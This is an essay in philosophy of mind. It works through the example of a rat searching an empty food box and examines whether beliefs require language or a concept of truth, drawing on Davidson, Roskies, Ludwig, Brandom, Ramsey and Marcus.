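# Belief without language or a concept of truth, and what it takes to know a rule one has learned

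## What the question asks

To believe something is to take it to be so. An adult who believes that there is a coffee mug on the desk, or that Trenton is the capital of New Jersey, could say so if asked. Philosophers disagree about whether a creature without language can believe anything. Charles Darwin wrote in 1871 that human minds differ from those of the higher animals in degree and not in kind, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Cognition* (2021) places this thesis at the root of modern research on animal minds. The philosopher Donald Davidson argued that animals and human infants have no beliefs because they have no language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) counts his as the most influential case against belief without language.

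A second, related question is what a learner without language would need in order to know that it had learned a rule. Learners are systems whose behaviour changes with experience, including animals, infants and artificial neural networks, and what they learn often fits a rule.

An example with one rat illustrates both questions. The rat can move freely around a small room with a left box and a right box. An experimenter keeps food in one box, sometimes for days, and then switches to the other. The boxes shut tightly enough that the rat can't smell which one holds the food. It has learned to go back to whichever box it last ate from. On Monday it eats from the left box. That night, while it sleeps in its cage, the experimenter moves the food to the right box. On Tuesday morning the rat runs to the left box and finds it empty. Did it believe, falsely, that the food was there?

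Most people would readily say that the rat went left because it wanted food and believed the food was in the left box. Someone else could put the same run down to habit, and more watching might not settle the matter. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on animal cognition, asking whether animals have beliefs takes both experiment and an analysis of what a belief is. Two people could agree on every movement the rat makes and every event in its brain, and still disagree about whether it has a belief, because they differ on what counts as one.

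The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines belief as, roughly, the attitude people have whenever they take something to be the case or regard it as true. *Belief* (Mandelbaum and Ballarini, 2025) keeps only the second half, defining belief as the attitude of regarding something as true. The two wordings mean much the same thing for an adult human, but they may not for a rat. We can easily suppose that a rat takes the food to be in the left box. Regarding it *as true* that the food is there seems to require more, as if the rat had to consider a claim and judge it true. Much of the dispute is about whether a rat can do the first without the second.

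Neither wording requires a believer to reflect on the belief. People believe many things and have only a few of them in mind at any moment. If the rat had a belief about the food, it had that belief even while it was asleep on Monday night.

### Being wrong, knowing that one can be wrong, and saying something wrong

"Can the rat be right or wrong?" is really several questions, and people slide between them.

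One is whether the rat can be in a state that is true or false. Beliefs differ from desires in this respect. If the rat believes that the food is in the left box and it isn't, the rat has made a mistake, whereas merely wanting the food to be there would involve no mistake. Philosophers say that a belief has correctness conditions, meaning that the world must be a certain way for the belief to be right. The correctness condition of the rat's state, if it has one, is that there is food in the left box, and on Tuesday there isn't.

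Roskies, in *Davidson on Believers*, distinguishes a technical concept of truth, of the kind a logician might define, from a modest one, which is the understanding that the world can differ from how one takes it to be. It would be unreasonable to make the technical concept a condition of belief, since plenty of people have beliefs and never study logic. The dispute is about whether belief requires the modest concept. When the rat searches the empty box, it may register only that there is no food there, or it may also register that it was wrong about the food. If it then goes to the right box, that is consistent with either possibility.

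An example in Murphy's teaching notes, *Donald Davidson*, illustrates the difference between making a mistake and being able to recognise one. The lip of the hammer orchid resembles a female wasp, and male wasps spread the orchid's pollen by copulating with it. Murphy says that whether the wasp has made a mistake depends on whether it was trying to copulate or trying to produce offspring, and that for a wasp there is no such distinction; it just does what it does. A man who fell for a plant shaped like a woman could have had a mistaken belief, because he could have known the difference. Murphy concludes that the wasp has no belief at all, mistaken or otherwise. One could object that the function of the wasp's eyes is to pick out females and that here they picked out a flower, which is an error whether or not the wasp could ever discover it. Someone who finds this objection natural thinks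 a state can be false without its owner having any idea of falsity, while someone who finds it a mere manner of speaking is leaning towards Davidson's view.

Another ability is making statements that are true or false, which the rat clearly can't do. This matters less than it seems to, because stating something is different from believing it, even for people who can talk. Someone who keeps an unpopular opinion private still holds it. A speaking clock that runs ten minutes slow produces false sentences all day, but nobody would say it understands the difference between the actual time and a belief about the time.

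So the rat's inability to state anything does not by itself show that none of its states is false. Davidson's argument for that conclusion is, in brief, that a creature has beliefs only if it has the concept of truth, and that it acquires this concept only through language.

### Propositions and attitudes towards them

Much of the literature puts the question in terms of propositions, which are the things people believe or say and are true or false. Murphy traces the word to the Latin *propositio*, which translated Aristotle's term for what a person asserts or denies. The German logician Gottlob Frege used the word *Gedanke*, "thought", for the same idea, and characterised thoughts as what can be true or false. A proposition is distinct from the words that express it, so the English sentence "Snow is white" and the German sentence "Schnee ist weiss" can express the same proposition.

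A propositional attitude is a state such as believing, wanting or fearing, directed at a proposition. We usually report one in the form "S believes that P", changing the verb for other attitudes. If Ahmed hopes that Alpha Centauri hosts intelligent life and his neighbour fears that it does, their attitudes differ but the proposition is the same. In the report "the rat believes that the food is in the left box", the subject is the rat, the attitude is belief and the proposition is that the food is in the left box. The report is in English, but that isn't evidence that the rat has a language, since we also describe rocks in English.

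Whether a rat could stand in this relation to a proposition depends partly on what propositions are, and philosophers disagree about that. Roskies lists three candidates: sentences, sets of possible worlds, and states of affairs.

The rat could have beliefs even if the sentence view is correct. Jerry Fodor, the view's best-known defender, had in mind sentences in an inner "language of thought", which nobody speaks and which he took to be innate and common to the whole species. As Roskies points out, an animal with a language of thought would have beliefs without using a public language. Some philosophers, including Gilbert Harman, tie the structure of belief more closely to the language the thinker has learned, and on their view it is harder to show that the rat has beliefs.

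David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker took a proposition to be a set of possible worlds, where a possible world is a complete way things could be. The rat's room makes a small model of this. Ignore everything except which boxes contain food, and there are four possible worlds:

W = {left only, right only, both, neither}

The proposition that there is food in the left box is the set of worlds in which there is food in the left box:

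P = {left only, both}

A belief with this content rules out the other two worlds, and it is true if the actual world belongs to P. On Monday the actual world is "left only", so the belief is true. While the rat sleeps that night, the experimenter changes the actual world to "right only", which is not in P, so the belief becomes false. To have the belief, the rat needs some way of treating certain possibilities as open and others as ruled out, and this account doesn't require words for that.

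The view has a well-known problem. "1 + 1 = 2" and "the cosine of 0 is 1" are both true in every possible world, so they correspond to the same set of worlds, and it seems to follow that anyone who believes one believes the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls that consequence absurd. Stalnaker replied that mathematical beliefs are really beliefs about sentences, but few have agreed. The problem is serious for a general theory of belief, but much less so for a theory of a rat's beliefs about where its food is.

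The main alternatives to sets of worlds are structured propositions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structured Propositions* describes as complex entities whose parts are arranged in a way that resembles the structure of the sentence. Crawford (2005), in *Propositions*, divides these accounts into two families, named after Bertrand Russell and Frege. On a Russellian account, the parts of the proposition about the food include the box itself, while on a Fregean account they include a way of thinking of the box. The Fregean account requires more of the rat, since the rat would have to think of the box in some particular way.

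States of affairs, which Ruth Barcan Marcus favoured, are simpler to explain. A state of affairs is an arrangement of things in the world that may or may not obtain, such as the food's being in the left box, and believing is a relation to it.

Roskies thinks we can pursue the question about animals without first deciding which theory of propositions is correct. People evidently stand in some relation to something proposition-like, and the remaining question is whether a creature without language can too. This seems right, provided that nobody chooses a theory of propositions because it excludes rats.

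### The rule that the rat has learned

Over the weeks, the rat's choices fit the rule of going where the food last was. On Tuesday it kept to this rule and went to the box it had last eaten from, but the food was somewhere else. The rat was wrong about the food, but that didn't make it wrong about the rule. To be wrong about the rule, it would have to believe it was following a different one.

Conforming to a rule means behaving as it requires, whatever the cause. If the rat lays a scent trail on its way home from each meal and follows the freshest trail the next day, it will go where the food last was without remembering anything about the food. If someone wipes the floor overnight, it will fail. Daniel Dennett and Fodor both discussed a chess example, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that makes the same point. A program has many specific strategies, which together make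 it nearly always try to get its queen out early. An onlooker can state that rule, but no state of the program corresponds to it. The program contains neither an instruction to get the queen out early nor anything from which one could quickly derive that instruction.

Representing a rule also requires an inner state that stands for the rule and produces the behaviour. A spreadsheet can do this. If someone enters the rule that each value in column B is twice the value in column A, a 4 in column A produces an 8 in column B because of that stored rule, and deleting the rule stops the doubling.

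A rat can represent where its food is without representing the rule it follows, and the two are easy to confuse. Suppose a rat has a single memory with two settings, left and right. Each meal sets the memory to the box where the rat ate, and on its next outing the rat heads for that box. The memory plausibly represents where the food is, but nothing in the rat represents the rule "go where the food last was", which describes how the memory works. If rats have beliefs, this rat could have a false belief about the food without representing any rule.

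Knowing that one has a rule is different from representing the rule. The spreadsheet represents its rule, but it would be odd to say that it knows it has one. In a less artificial example, psychologists ask people to memorise pairs of words, such as bird with truck and stove with desk. Two weeks later, a person may not consciously remember most of the pairs, yet find them easier to learn the second time. Some memory of the first lesson remains and affects performance, but the person can't report it. Psychologists call such memory or knowledge implicit.

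Philosophers use "implicit" in a different sense. Anyone who believes that there are eight planets also implicitly believes that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end. People don't store each of these beliefs separately, but they can produce one when asked. The forgotten word pairs are roughly the reverse case, because a record may well be stored but the person can't produce it. In what follows, "implicit knowledge" has the psychologists' meaning of knowledge that shapes performance but that its owner can't report or doesn't know it has.

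The rat knows how to get fed in the way a cyclist knows how to ride. To know *that* it goes where the food last was, it would need some state about itself, in addition to whatever steers it to the box, and what kind of state is harder to say. On the traditional view, knowledge is a kind of belief, so the second question depends partly on the first. If the rat has no beliefs, it doesn't know its own rule, but it could have beliefs about food and boxes without knowing anything about its rule.

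### Four positions on whether the rat believes

Lingualists, most prominently Davidson, hold that only creatures with language have beliefs, so the rat that went to an empty box on Tuesday did not believe anything false. Dispositionalists and interpretationists hold that to believe something is to fit a certain pattern of actual and possible behaviour, so the rat believed the food was on the left if that belief makes sense of enough of what it does and would do. For representationalists, the rat had a false belief if an internal state represented the food's location, guided the rat accordingly, and was false on Tuesday morning. Glock's *Animals, thoughts and concepts* defends an intermediate position that allows animals simple thoughts, so the rat may well have believed something, within limits that still need working out.

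The pattern view and the inner-state view are accounts of what a belief is, while lingualism and the intermediate position are about who can have one, so a philosopher can hold one of each. Davidson, for example, thought that belief is a matter of interpretable patterns and that only speakers display the right ones. Dennett, the other leading interpretationist, disagreed about who can have beliefs, and accepted that even a chess-playing machine could have them if it were sophisticated enough.

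## The case that belief requires a concept of truth

Davidson argued at length in *Rational Animals* (1982) that only a creature with language can believe anything. He denied that rats have beliefs, but not because he thought they were stupid. He granted that creatures without language can tell colours and shapes apart, learn from experience, and respond to new things as they have learned to respond to old ones. He also granted that we explain what dogs and frogs do by saying what they want and believe, and that we have no other general way to explain it. *Thought and Talk* (1975) begins with intuitions on both sides. It is easy to credit a dog that barks up the wrong tree with the belief that the squirrel is up there, but crediting dogs with beliefs also seems anthropomorphic.

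Roskies lays the argument out as three premises and a conclusion:

- Whoever has propositional attitudes has beliefs.
- Whoever has beliefs has the concept of belief.
- Whoever has the concept of belief has language.
- So whoever has propositional attitudes has language.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it must reject at least one premise. Few people dispute that attitudes require beliefs. The rat can hardly hope for food in the left box without having some beliefs, such as that there is a box. Davidson uses "language" to mean the ability to express many thoughts and, above all, to interpret what others say. He did not hold that each thought needs its own sentence, or that people can think only what they can say.

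Davidson argues that even if talk of beliefs explains what the rat does, that is not reason enough to think it has beliefs. He compares the rat to a heat-seeking missile. Someone who knew nothing about missiles might have no better way to explain its turns than to suppose that it wanted to destroy an aeroplane and believed that turning would help. This onlooker would be justified but wrong, since the missile turns as it does because people who had that desire and those beliefs built it to. Davidson admits that the comparison is limited, since animals behave in many more ways than missiles do and we often lack a better explanation of what they do. He therefore needs an independent reason for thinking that the rat lacks something every believer has.

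### Surprise and the concept of belief

Davidson supports this with the example of a man who believes there is a coin in his pocket, empties the pocket and finds no coin. The man stops believing that the coin is there, but Davidson thinks surprise takes more than this change of mind. The man must also notice a contrast between what he believed before and what he believes now. A loud bang could startle him without this, but to be surprised about the coin he must come to think that his earlier belief was false, which is a belief about a belief.

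Davidson then claims that nobody could have the general stock of beliefs that any one belief requires without being open to surprises of this kind. If he is right, every believer has the concept of belief. Since a belief can be true or false, anyone who has the concept of belief also has what Davidson calls the concept of objective truth. This is the modest concept described earlier, the understanding that things may not be as one takes them to be. Davidson points out in *Externalisms* that even sceptics assume that beliefs are objectively true or false, because otherwise they would have nothing to doubt.

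He tests the idea on a story by the philosopher Donald Weiss. Arthur, a "superdog" from another planet, hatches alone on Earth. He has no language and has never met another creature. People watch him through one-way mirrors. One day he heats a piece of shiny metal but still can't hammer it out. He tries again, more slowly, and fails again. He paces, sits down and stares straight ahead for fifteen minutes, then leaps up, piles wood on the fire and heats the metal again. This time the hammering works, and he cooks himself a meal.

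Weiss took this as strong evidence that Arthur had reflected on his own beliefs. Davidson objects that Weiss's description of the movements assumes what Weiss wants to prove, but he agrees that if Arthur really was surprised, Arthur had beliefs and thoughts about them. They disagree about whether a creature that had never communicated with anyone could be surprised.

Davidson's demand has some support that doesn't depend on the word "surprise". Something can go wrong and be corrected without grasping anything. In a passage that Couto (2022) quotes from his later work, Davidson compares toilet training a child or a dog to fixing a bathtub so that it won't overflow. The training changes what the dog does, but it doesn't teach the dog that what it did before was *incorrect*. If the rat's trips to the boxes are like this, experience has changed the rat's behavior without teaching it that any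 earlier trip was incorrect. The observer can call the trip to the left box a mistake, but only by the observer's standards. Davidson thinks that to have a mistaken belief, the rat would have to fall short of a standard of its own.

### Two creatures and one object

Even if every believer needs the concept of belief, Davidson still has to show why the concept requires language. He says that communication is clearly enough for having it. Two people who disagree about whether there is food in the left box must have the same claim in mind, and each must understand that it is true or false of a world they share.

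Ludwig (2011), in *Triangulation Triangulated*, explains how interpreting speech involves the idea of error. To interpret someone, we assume that she is largely rational and mostly right about her surroundings. These assumptions sometimes conflict. Suppose a woman who has always used "cormorant" for cormorants points at a floating log and says "a cormorant". It makes far more sense to conclude that she has mistaken the log for a cormorant than that her word also covers logs or that she has suddenly lost her reason. An interpreter with no concept of false belief couldn't draw that conclusion, so we regularly use that concept when we interpret speech.

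Davidson also has to show that a creature could get the concept *only* through communication, and he admits he doesn't know how. He offers an analogy with surveying instead. Someone who can't move from one spot can tell what direction a tree is in, but not how far away it is. Someone who can move can take a second sighting and work out the distance, a method surveyors call triangulation. If she looks from two points ten metres apart, and at each the line to the tree makes an angle of 60 degrees with the line between the points, the tree is about 8.7 metres from that line. Davidson thinks that with a single sighting, the question of how far away the tree is would have no content.

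In the case of belief, the two points are two creatures responding to the same object, and the line between them is language. A learner points and asks what that is, and a teacher answers "a cormorant". Each is responding both to the bird and to the other. When the learner gets it wrong, the teacher's response differs from hers, so she has something besides her own response to check it against. Davidson says that for a small child these exchanges begin as mere associations, but that the child is on its way to learning what it is to judge a response right or wrong.

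Davidson later used triangulation to answer a separate question, which is what determines the object of a thought. A thought about a cow has many causes, including the cow, the light it reflects and the stimulation of the thinker's eyes. Davidson argues that the thought is about the cow because, when two creatures respond alike to a cow and to each other's responses, the causal chains leading to their responses meet at the cow. Ludwig finds this of little help. When two people watching the news exclaim at the same moment, the screen is a common cause of their exclamations, but so are the broadcast signal, the studio and the distant event in the news. Adding a second viewer rules out what happens in one viewer's eyes alone, but not the earlier causes that affect both viewers. Even if triangulation did determine what a thought is about, that would not show that a thinker needs the idea of being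 wrong.

### Fellows's empty box and Brandom's parrot

Roger Fellows found Davidson's argument inadequate but agreed with its conclusion. In *Animal Belief* (2000), he argued that a believer must be able to tell true beliefs from false ones, and a change in its beliefs from a change in the world.

The rat example illustrates what he is asking for. In the original story, the food was in the left box on Monday, and the experimenter moved it overnight. In a variant, the rat sees the experimenter's hand go into the left box on Monday and believes there is food there, but the hand is empty. Either way, the rat finds an empty box on Tuesday. In the original story its belief was true until the experimenter moved the food, whereas in the variant it was false from the start. To tell these cases apart, it seems, the rat would have to consider what it would have found if it had looked on Monday night.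 Fellows holds that such counterfactual thought, about what would have happened if things had gone differently, requires language. He holds that the fixing of belief requires language too.

Fellows is right that a change in belief differs from a change in the world, and that a believer that couldn't detect the difference would be badly placed to learn from its errors. But the difference also has practical consequences. A rat that had been wrong all along would do well to stop trusting the hand, while a rat whose food had moved would do better to check the boxes more often. If a rat adjusted appropriately each time, it would be treating the cases differently without using language. One can still question whether that amounts to telling a change in belief from a change in the world, but it would take a further argument to show that doing so requires language.

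Robert Brandom, a philosopher who explains meaning by the inferences people make, argues in *Making It Explicit* (1994) that having a concept takes more than responding reliably to things. A trainer can teach a parrot to squawk "That's red" whenever someone shows it something red, and the parrot may be as reliable as a person. But iron also responds reliably to damp, by rusting, and it has no concept of damp. According to Brandom, the parrot doesn't grasp what follows from its words. A person who calls a thing red knows that it is therefore coloured and not green, and that hearing it was scarlet would have been reason enough to call it red. She can use her remark as a reason for another claim and can give reasons for the remark itself. Brandom thinks she has the concept of red because she can take part in this practice with other speakers.

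This helps explain how knowing what a claim means could bring the idea of error with it. If the person takes the thing outside and sees that it is green, she has to withdraw what she said, because she knows that the claims exclude each other. The parrot will just make a different noise, or none. The parrot shows that producing the right word is not enough for belief, but Davidson's opponents never said it was. They can say that the rat is in the opposite position, with no words but perhaps some grasp of consequences. If it knows that exactly one box has food, finds the left one empty and goes straight to the right one, it acts as if it had drawn a conclusion. We could not tell from one such trip whether it had, because it may only have learned to leave empty boxes for full ones. But the parrot's case does not show that only a speaker could draw the conclusion.

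### Does every belief need another belief about it?

Davidson's claim that believers need the concept of belief can seem to lead to an infinite regress. If the rat can believe that there is food in the left box only if it also believes that it believes this, then that second belief requires a third belief about it, and so on without end, so no creature could have even one belief.

The regress does not arise on Davidson's actual view. He says that thinking need not be self-conscious and that someone can believe something without believing that she believes it. He requires only that a creature with any beliefs have the concept of belief, and so have a belief about *some* belief. One such belief is enough, and the creature need not have a further belief about that one. The man with the coin can believe thousands of things about his house and his friends without thinking of any of them as beliefs,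 so long as he can think "I was wrong about that" when the occasion arises.

Roskies raises a better objection, that a creature could have beliefs about its beliefs only if it could already believe things, so believing seems to come first. Pompe-Alama, in *Crediting Animals with the Ability to Think*, likewise allows that a thinker may need the concept of belief to recognise that she has beliefs, but asks why the thinker should need it simply to have them. Pompe-Alama also suggests that children may need to be able to ascribe attitudes before they can develop a mature concept of belief.

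Davidson can reply that beliefs and the concept of belief arrive together. He thinks attitudes come only as a set, though he allows borderline cases. Two abilities can each require the other, as buying and selling do. But this shows only that beliefs and the concept could arrive together, not that they must. To show that they must, Davidson relies on surprise, and this is the weakest part of his argument. Having beliefs plausibly requires being able to change them, but Davidson himself says that surprise takes a further step, and he asserts without argument that every believer must be capable of it. A creature that stopped believing there was food in the left box and started believing there was none, without ever comparing the two beliefs, would be a limited believer, but Davidson never shows that it would not be a believer at all.

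Couto observes that Davidson seems to have dropped surprise in later papers and based his argument directly on the concept of belief. This avoids disputes about whether an animal that looks surprised really is, but it still doesn't show that having a belief requires having the concept of belief.

### Three senses of "concept of belief"

Roskies finds three things it could mean for a rat to have a "concept of belief", and argues that none of them makes all of Davidson's premises true.

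In the demanding sense, a creature has the concept if it can attribute false beliefs to others and understand how someone could come by them. Psychologists test for this by asking children where someone will look for an object that was moved while she was away. Many of them think children first succeed at about four. But a child of two or three can say "I think the ball is under the bed", and hardly anyone doubts that such a child has beliefs. If four is the right age, then, some believers lack the demanding concept. Other psychologists think that much younger infants already understand false belief and that the usual tests hide this by relying too heavily on language. If they are right, the demanding concept does not depend on language. Either way, one of Davidson's premises is false, and Roskies can show this without settling the dispute about infants.

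Roskies doubts that Davidson meant anything so demanding, and his remarks about the coin support her. They suggest the weak sense, in which the concept of belief is no more than the modest concept of truth. The claim that a believer needs this much is more plausible. Roskies then argues that creatures without language have this concept, because infants and monkeys look longer at outcomes that violate their expectations. She reasons that an infant who expected two toys and sees one must register the mismatch and trust what it sees over what it expected, and that this is, in essence, recognising that beliefs can fail to match the world.

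This argument is too quick, because a system can register a mismatch and correct it without understanding that things may not be as it takes them to be. A car's navigation system predicts that the car is on the motorway, receives a satellite signal that puts it on the slip road, and moves the dot to match the signal. Nobody would credit it with that understanding. Infants may well have it, but to show that they do, an experiment would have to detect more than a mismatch followed by a correction. Davidson distinguished being startled from being surprised to mark this difference. Roskies is trying to show that the weak concept doesn't need language, but relies on an ability that requires less than that concept.

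The intermediate sense is the ability to attribute mental states to oneself or others, without necessarily understanding false belief. If attributing states such as seeing is enough, language seems unnecessary. Roskies cites work in which a low-ranking primate approaches food in the presence of a dominant male only when the male can't see it. The intermediate sense may instead require attributing beliefs, understood as states that represent the world and help to explain behaviour. Roskies finds no compelling evidence that any nonhuman animal can do this, but she points to evidence from fifteen-month-old infants, which she admits is the least well established. She also asks why a creature should have to attribute beliefs to others to have any of its own, and finds no argument in Davidson that it must.

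In her view, the argument seems compelling because readers change senses halfway through. They have the weak sense in mind when they agree that believers need the concept of belief, and the demanding sense when they agree that the concept requires language. Each premise then looks true, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because the premises are about different concepts. This explanation is convincing for readers who do this, and it defeats the version of the argument that uses the demanding sense throughout. The versions that use the weak and intermediate senses each have an unproved premise, but none that is clearly refuted. To rescue the argument, Davidson would have to show that even the modest understanding of belief in the weak sense is impossible without language, which he tried to do with triangulation.

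### Finding out alone that one was wrong

Ludwig argues that a solitary thinker could supply the contrast between being right and being wrong for herself, by looking at the same scene at different times. She sees what she takes to be a man standing on a hillside. Two minutes later, from closer up, she sees only a small withered tree where she thought the man was. These two beliefs don't contradict each other, since there might have been a man earlier and a tree now. But she also believes that trees don't spring up in minutes and that men don't turn into trees. She can't consistently keep all these beliefs, and the sensible one to give up is the belief that there was a man on the hillside.

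The thinker works out, without a teacher correcting her, that the world has stayed the same and that she was mistaken about it. This is the discrimination Fellows asked for. Ludwig says that revising her beliefs doesn't require the concept of belief, but that if she has the concept, her own experience gives her occasion to apply it. The hillside case is a fairly direct counterexample to Davidson's claim, made elsewhere, that without communication there would be nothing on which to base the idea of being wrong.

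It doesn't show that the thinker could do without language. She relies on quite general beliefs about trees and men, and Davidson doubted that a creature without language could have such beliefs. But if that is the problem, it is no longer that she needs a second creature to triangulate with.

Ludwig also questions the principle behind Davidson's analogy, that a creature can have a concept only if the concept has some use in its experience. Having a concept is an ability, so perhaps it is enough that the creature *could* use it in suitable circumstances. Then someone who had never spoken to anybody might still have the concept of belief, as long as she was able to communicate. Davidson would have to give up the claim that thought requires actual communication. Ludwig points out that Davidson could still claim that thought requires language, provided that only communication gives the idea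 of error any use.

A second creature may not need to speak, either. Ludwig thinks one creature without language might recognise that another has a view of the same scene, and make better sense of its behaviour by treating it as mistaken, as we do when we say that the dog is barking up the wrong tree. Davidson can't rule this out by saying that creatures without language have no views, because that is what he is trying to prove. Roskies also sees no reason why the triangle should need speech when joint action might be enough.

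Davidson gave an answer of sorts in a later paper, where he said that one creature's observing another is not enough, and that only communication makes creatures aware that they share a world. Roskies's other objection applies here. A creature can learn from another's disagreement only if it already regards the other as part of a world outside itself. Otherwise, the other's response is just one more thing that happens to it, like a noise or a smell. So a creature that learns from disagreement must already have some idea of an independent world. Talking to people may well make a child's idea of objectivity clearer, but Davidson's argument requires the idea to begin with talking.

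### A denial or a doubt?

Couto thinks most readers have misunderstood Davidson's aim. On her reading, he argued only that we could never confirm that creatures without language have thoughts, not that they have none. Saying that the rat believes there is food on the left helps us explain and predict what it does. But countless other sets of beliefs would fit the same behaviour, and so would an explanation that mentions no beliefs. Without speech, she argues, we cannot tell whether the rat goes left for a reason or merely responds to causes.

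She applies this to vervet monkeys, whose young often give the wrong alarm call and seem to be corrected by adults. The adults may be spotting errors or just adapting to what the young do, and we can't tell which by watching them. Couto adds a strong condition on belief: the creature must be able to follow a rule, knowing that it is acting on the rule and able to do otherwise. This would connect the two questions about the rat, because it could not believe anything about the food unless it could also know a rule that it followed.

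Some passages in Davidson favour Couto's reading. He says we can explain monkeys' danger cries without attributing beliefs to them, but adds that he isn't arguing that they have none. In *Thought and Talk* he calls his account a proposal that nobody is obliged to accept. Couto also relies on his remark in *Rational Animals* that his considerations only "point in the direction of language", but that remark comes before he reaches the concept of belief, and it refers to his earlier points about the content of beliefs and how they are connected. In the same essay he states his thesis that a creature cannot have a thought unless it has language. He also says that the onlooker who credits the missile with beliefs is wrong, which is a stronger claim than that the onlooker can't confirm them.

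A purely sceptical reading of Davidson also conflicts with his own interpretationist theory of mind. As Roskies explains, an interpretationist thinks a creature believes whatever the best interpretation of it would attribute to it. If no interpretation could ever establish that the rat has beliefs, an interpretationist shouldn't conclude that it might have beliefs that nobody can detect. It seems fairer to say that Davidson meant to deny beliefs to creatures without language, but admitted that he lacked the argument to do so. Couto's weaker conclusion is closer to what Davidson's arguments could support than to what Davidson thought.

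Couto herself raises an objection to even the weaker conclusion. Human behaviour is also open to rival interpretations. A woman pulling on both ends of a string may want to break it, or she may be struggling against herself to see which side wins. If she says she wants to break it, that helps, but Davidson held that interpreting words leaves alternatives open as well. If open alternatives prevent us from confirming the rat's beliefs, they ought to prevent us from confirming hers. Couto once replied that speech leaves fewer alternatives open, but later withdrew the reply because some alternatives still remain. She now says that language brings in standards of reasoning that justify describing what someone does in mental terms at all. She admits that some readers will find this unconvincing.

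Her earlier reply was the better one. We rarely confirm anything by eliminating every alternative. In Roskies's example, a doctor can take a rash as evidence of Lyme disease even though some rashes have other causes and some patients have no rash. Speech is very good evidence of what someone believes, but it isn't the only evidence, and other evidence sometimes outweighs it. Pompe-Alama imagines a neighbour who says he is saving up for a summer holiday and the next day walks into the casino where he usually loses his money. Most of us would give more weight to the casino visit than to what he said.

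## Belief as a pattern in what a creature does

If the neighbour's trip to the casino can outweigh what he says about his savings, then perhaps believing something is largely a matter of what you do and would do. On this view, the rat believed there was food in the left box if it tended to act in ways that would make sense if the food were there and the rat wanted it. Believing in this sense requires no words and doesn't obviously require any idea of being wrong.

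### Ramsey's chicken

Frank Ramsey gave a simple example of this view in his half of Ramsey and Moore's 1927 symposium, *Facts and Propositions*. A chicken has unpleasant experiences with a certain kind of caterpillar and stops eating them. Ramsey thought we could say that the chicken believes these caterpillars are poisonous, and mean only that it avoids them because of those experiences. Avoiding them is useful if they are poisonous, but otherwise the chicken misses a meal. More generally, Ramsey suggested that any set of actions that is useful if and only if p might be called a belief that p, and that such a belief is true when the actions are useful.

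The chicken's belief therefore has a correctness condition, although the chicken has no notion of correctness. Ramsey also thought that someone who says "It is true that Caesar was murdered" is only saying that Caesar was murdered, and adds the extra words for emphasis or style. If he is right, regarding it as true that the food is on the left requires no more than taking the food to be on the left. Davidson could accept this account of the word "true" and still insist that a believer must understand that it could be mistaken. The chicken challenges him more directly, because that understanding plays no part in what Ramsey calls its belief.

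But Ramsey also called "belief" an ambiguous term. He set aside the chicken's kind, without belittling it, to discuss beliefs that a thinker consciously asserts or denies in words or other symbols. He still looked to causes and effects, proposing that disbelieving "p" and believing "not-p" count as the same attitude because they share many of their causes and lead to the same kind of behaviour. He added that no single action always follows from a belief, and that a belief may lead to action only in particular circumstances.

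### Success semantics

Later philosophers turned the remark about the chicken into a general theory called success semantics, on which a belief's truth condition is whatever would make the actions it produces succeed. Nanay (2012), in *Success semantics*, discusses J. T. Whyte's version, on which the truth condition is what guarantees that the belief, combined with any desire, would cause an action that fulfils the desire. Suppose a rat goes to the left box when it is hungry, but goes right when it is well fed and wants to avoid the bigger rats that gather around food. The success of both actions depends on the food being in the left box, so that is what the rat believes.

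However, the well-fed rat also relies on a belief about where bigger rats gather. If that belief is false, the rat's plan may fail even though it is right about the food. For this reason, the philosopher Simon Blackburn objected that one true belief can't guarantee success. The standard reply is to compare many actions, much as one solves several equations with several unknowns. The belief about the food combines with different beliefs on different occasions, and its truth condition is what it contributes to success on all those occasions.

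A harder problem is that an action can fail even when every belief behind it is true. In Nanay's example, someone who wants cookies correctly believes that they are in a particular cupboard and knows where to find it, but doesn't know that it is locked. Whyte replied that people who act also believe that nothing will get in their way, and that this belief is false here.

Nanay argues that this reply fails however we understand the extra belief. If it is a belief people need in order to be motivated to act, they need only believe that they have some chance of success, and that belief can be true even if they fail. If it is defined as whatever belief would guarantee success if it were true and added to the others, then true beliefs guarantee success only by definition. Nanay's argument seems right, and the reply is even less plausible for a rat, which would have to believe that nothing would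 go wrong on its way to the food.

Nanay proposes keeping the theory for the simple states that immediately guide action. These states represent the properties of things that matter to the action, and the action is more likely to go well when they are correct. But Nanay denies that these states are beliefs, so his version could explain what guides the rat to the box without showing that the rat believes anything. In *Still Unsuccessful*, González de Prado Salas (2018) argues that the theory's problems remain even in revised versions such as Nanay's.

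### Marcus on belief without sentences

*Marcus on Belief and Belief in the Impossible* (Richard, 2013) explains the American logician Ruth Barcan Marcus's definition of belief. To believe a state of affairs is to be disposed to behave, given one's situation, wants and needs, in ways that would be appropriate if it were the case. This definition doesn't require true beliefs to guarantee success. If there is food in the left box, going left is appropriate for a hungry rat, even if the lid turns out to be stuck.

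Marcus thought philosophers had been misled by picturing belief as inward assent to a sentence. She said that animals and children who can't yet speak have beliefs and make choices, and that there is no reason to think they use sentences to do so. Her 1990 chapter *Some Revisionary Proposals About Belief and Believing* lists some conditions that she took most philosophers to accept, none of which requires the believer to have a language. The conditions are that believing relates a believer to an object; that believers can acquire, replace and abandon beliefs; that beliefs help to explain action, along with desires, needs and circumstances; and that some beliefs are justified or rational and others aren't.

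Marcus's view makes it hard to see how a belief could be false. If a dog thinks its bone is in the yard and someone has thrown the bone away, the dog is wrong. But she held that states of affairs only obtain or fail to obtain, and are not true or false. Dispositions aren't true or false either. Richard imagines a dog that avoids thin ice and barks at people who walk on it, and neither tendency seems to be something that could be true.

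Richard suggests an answer on Marcus's behalf. A sentence is true if the state of affairs it expresses obtains. We can then call a state of affairs true, in a derivative sense, if a sentence expressing it would be true, and call the dog's belief true if its object is true in this sense. He compares the dog's dispositions to the rings of a tree, which are neither true nor false but indicate the tree's age, and what they indicate can be true. This explanation refers to sentences, but the dog doesn't need to have any, and whether its bone is in the yard doesn't depend on anyone's saying so.

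Marcus thought of rationality in terms of behaviour too. Someone who says she loves her partner but treats her badly is irrational, even if she has made no mistake in logic, because the things she does don't fit together. What a person says is part of her behaviour and doesn't automatically settle what she believes. *The Status of Delusion in the Light of Marcus's Revisionary Proposals* (2013) applies this point to patients with delusions, and recommends asking whether a patient genuinely believes what she says rather than whether delusions are beliefs.

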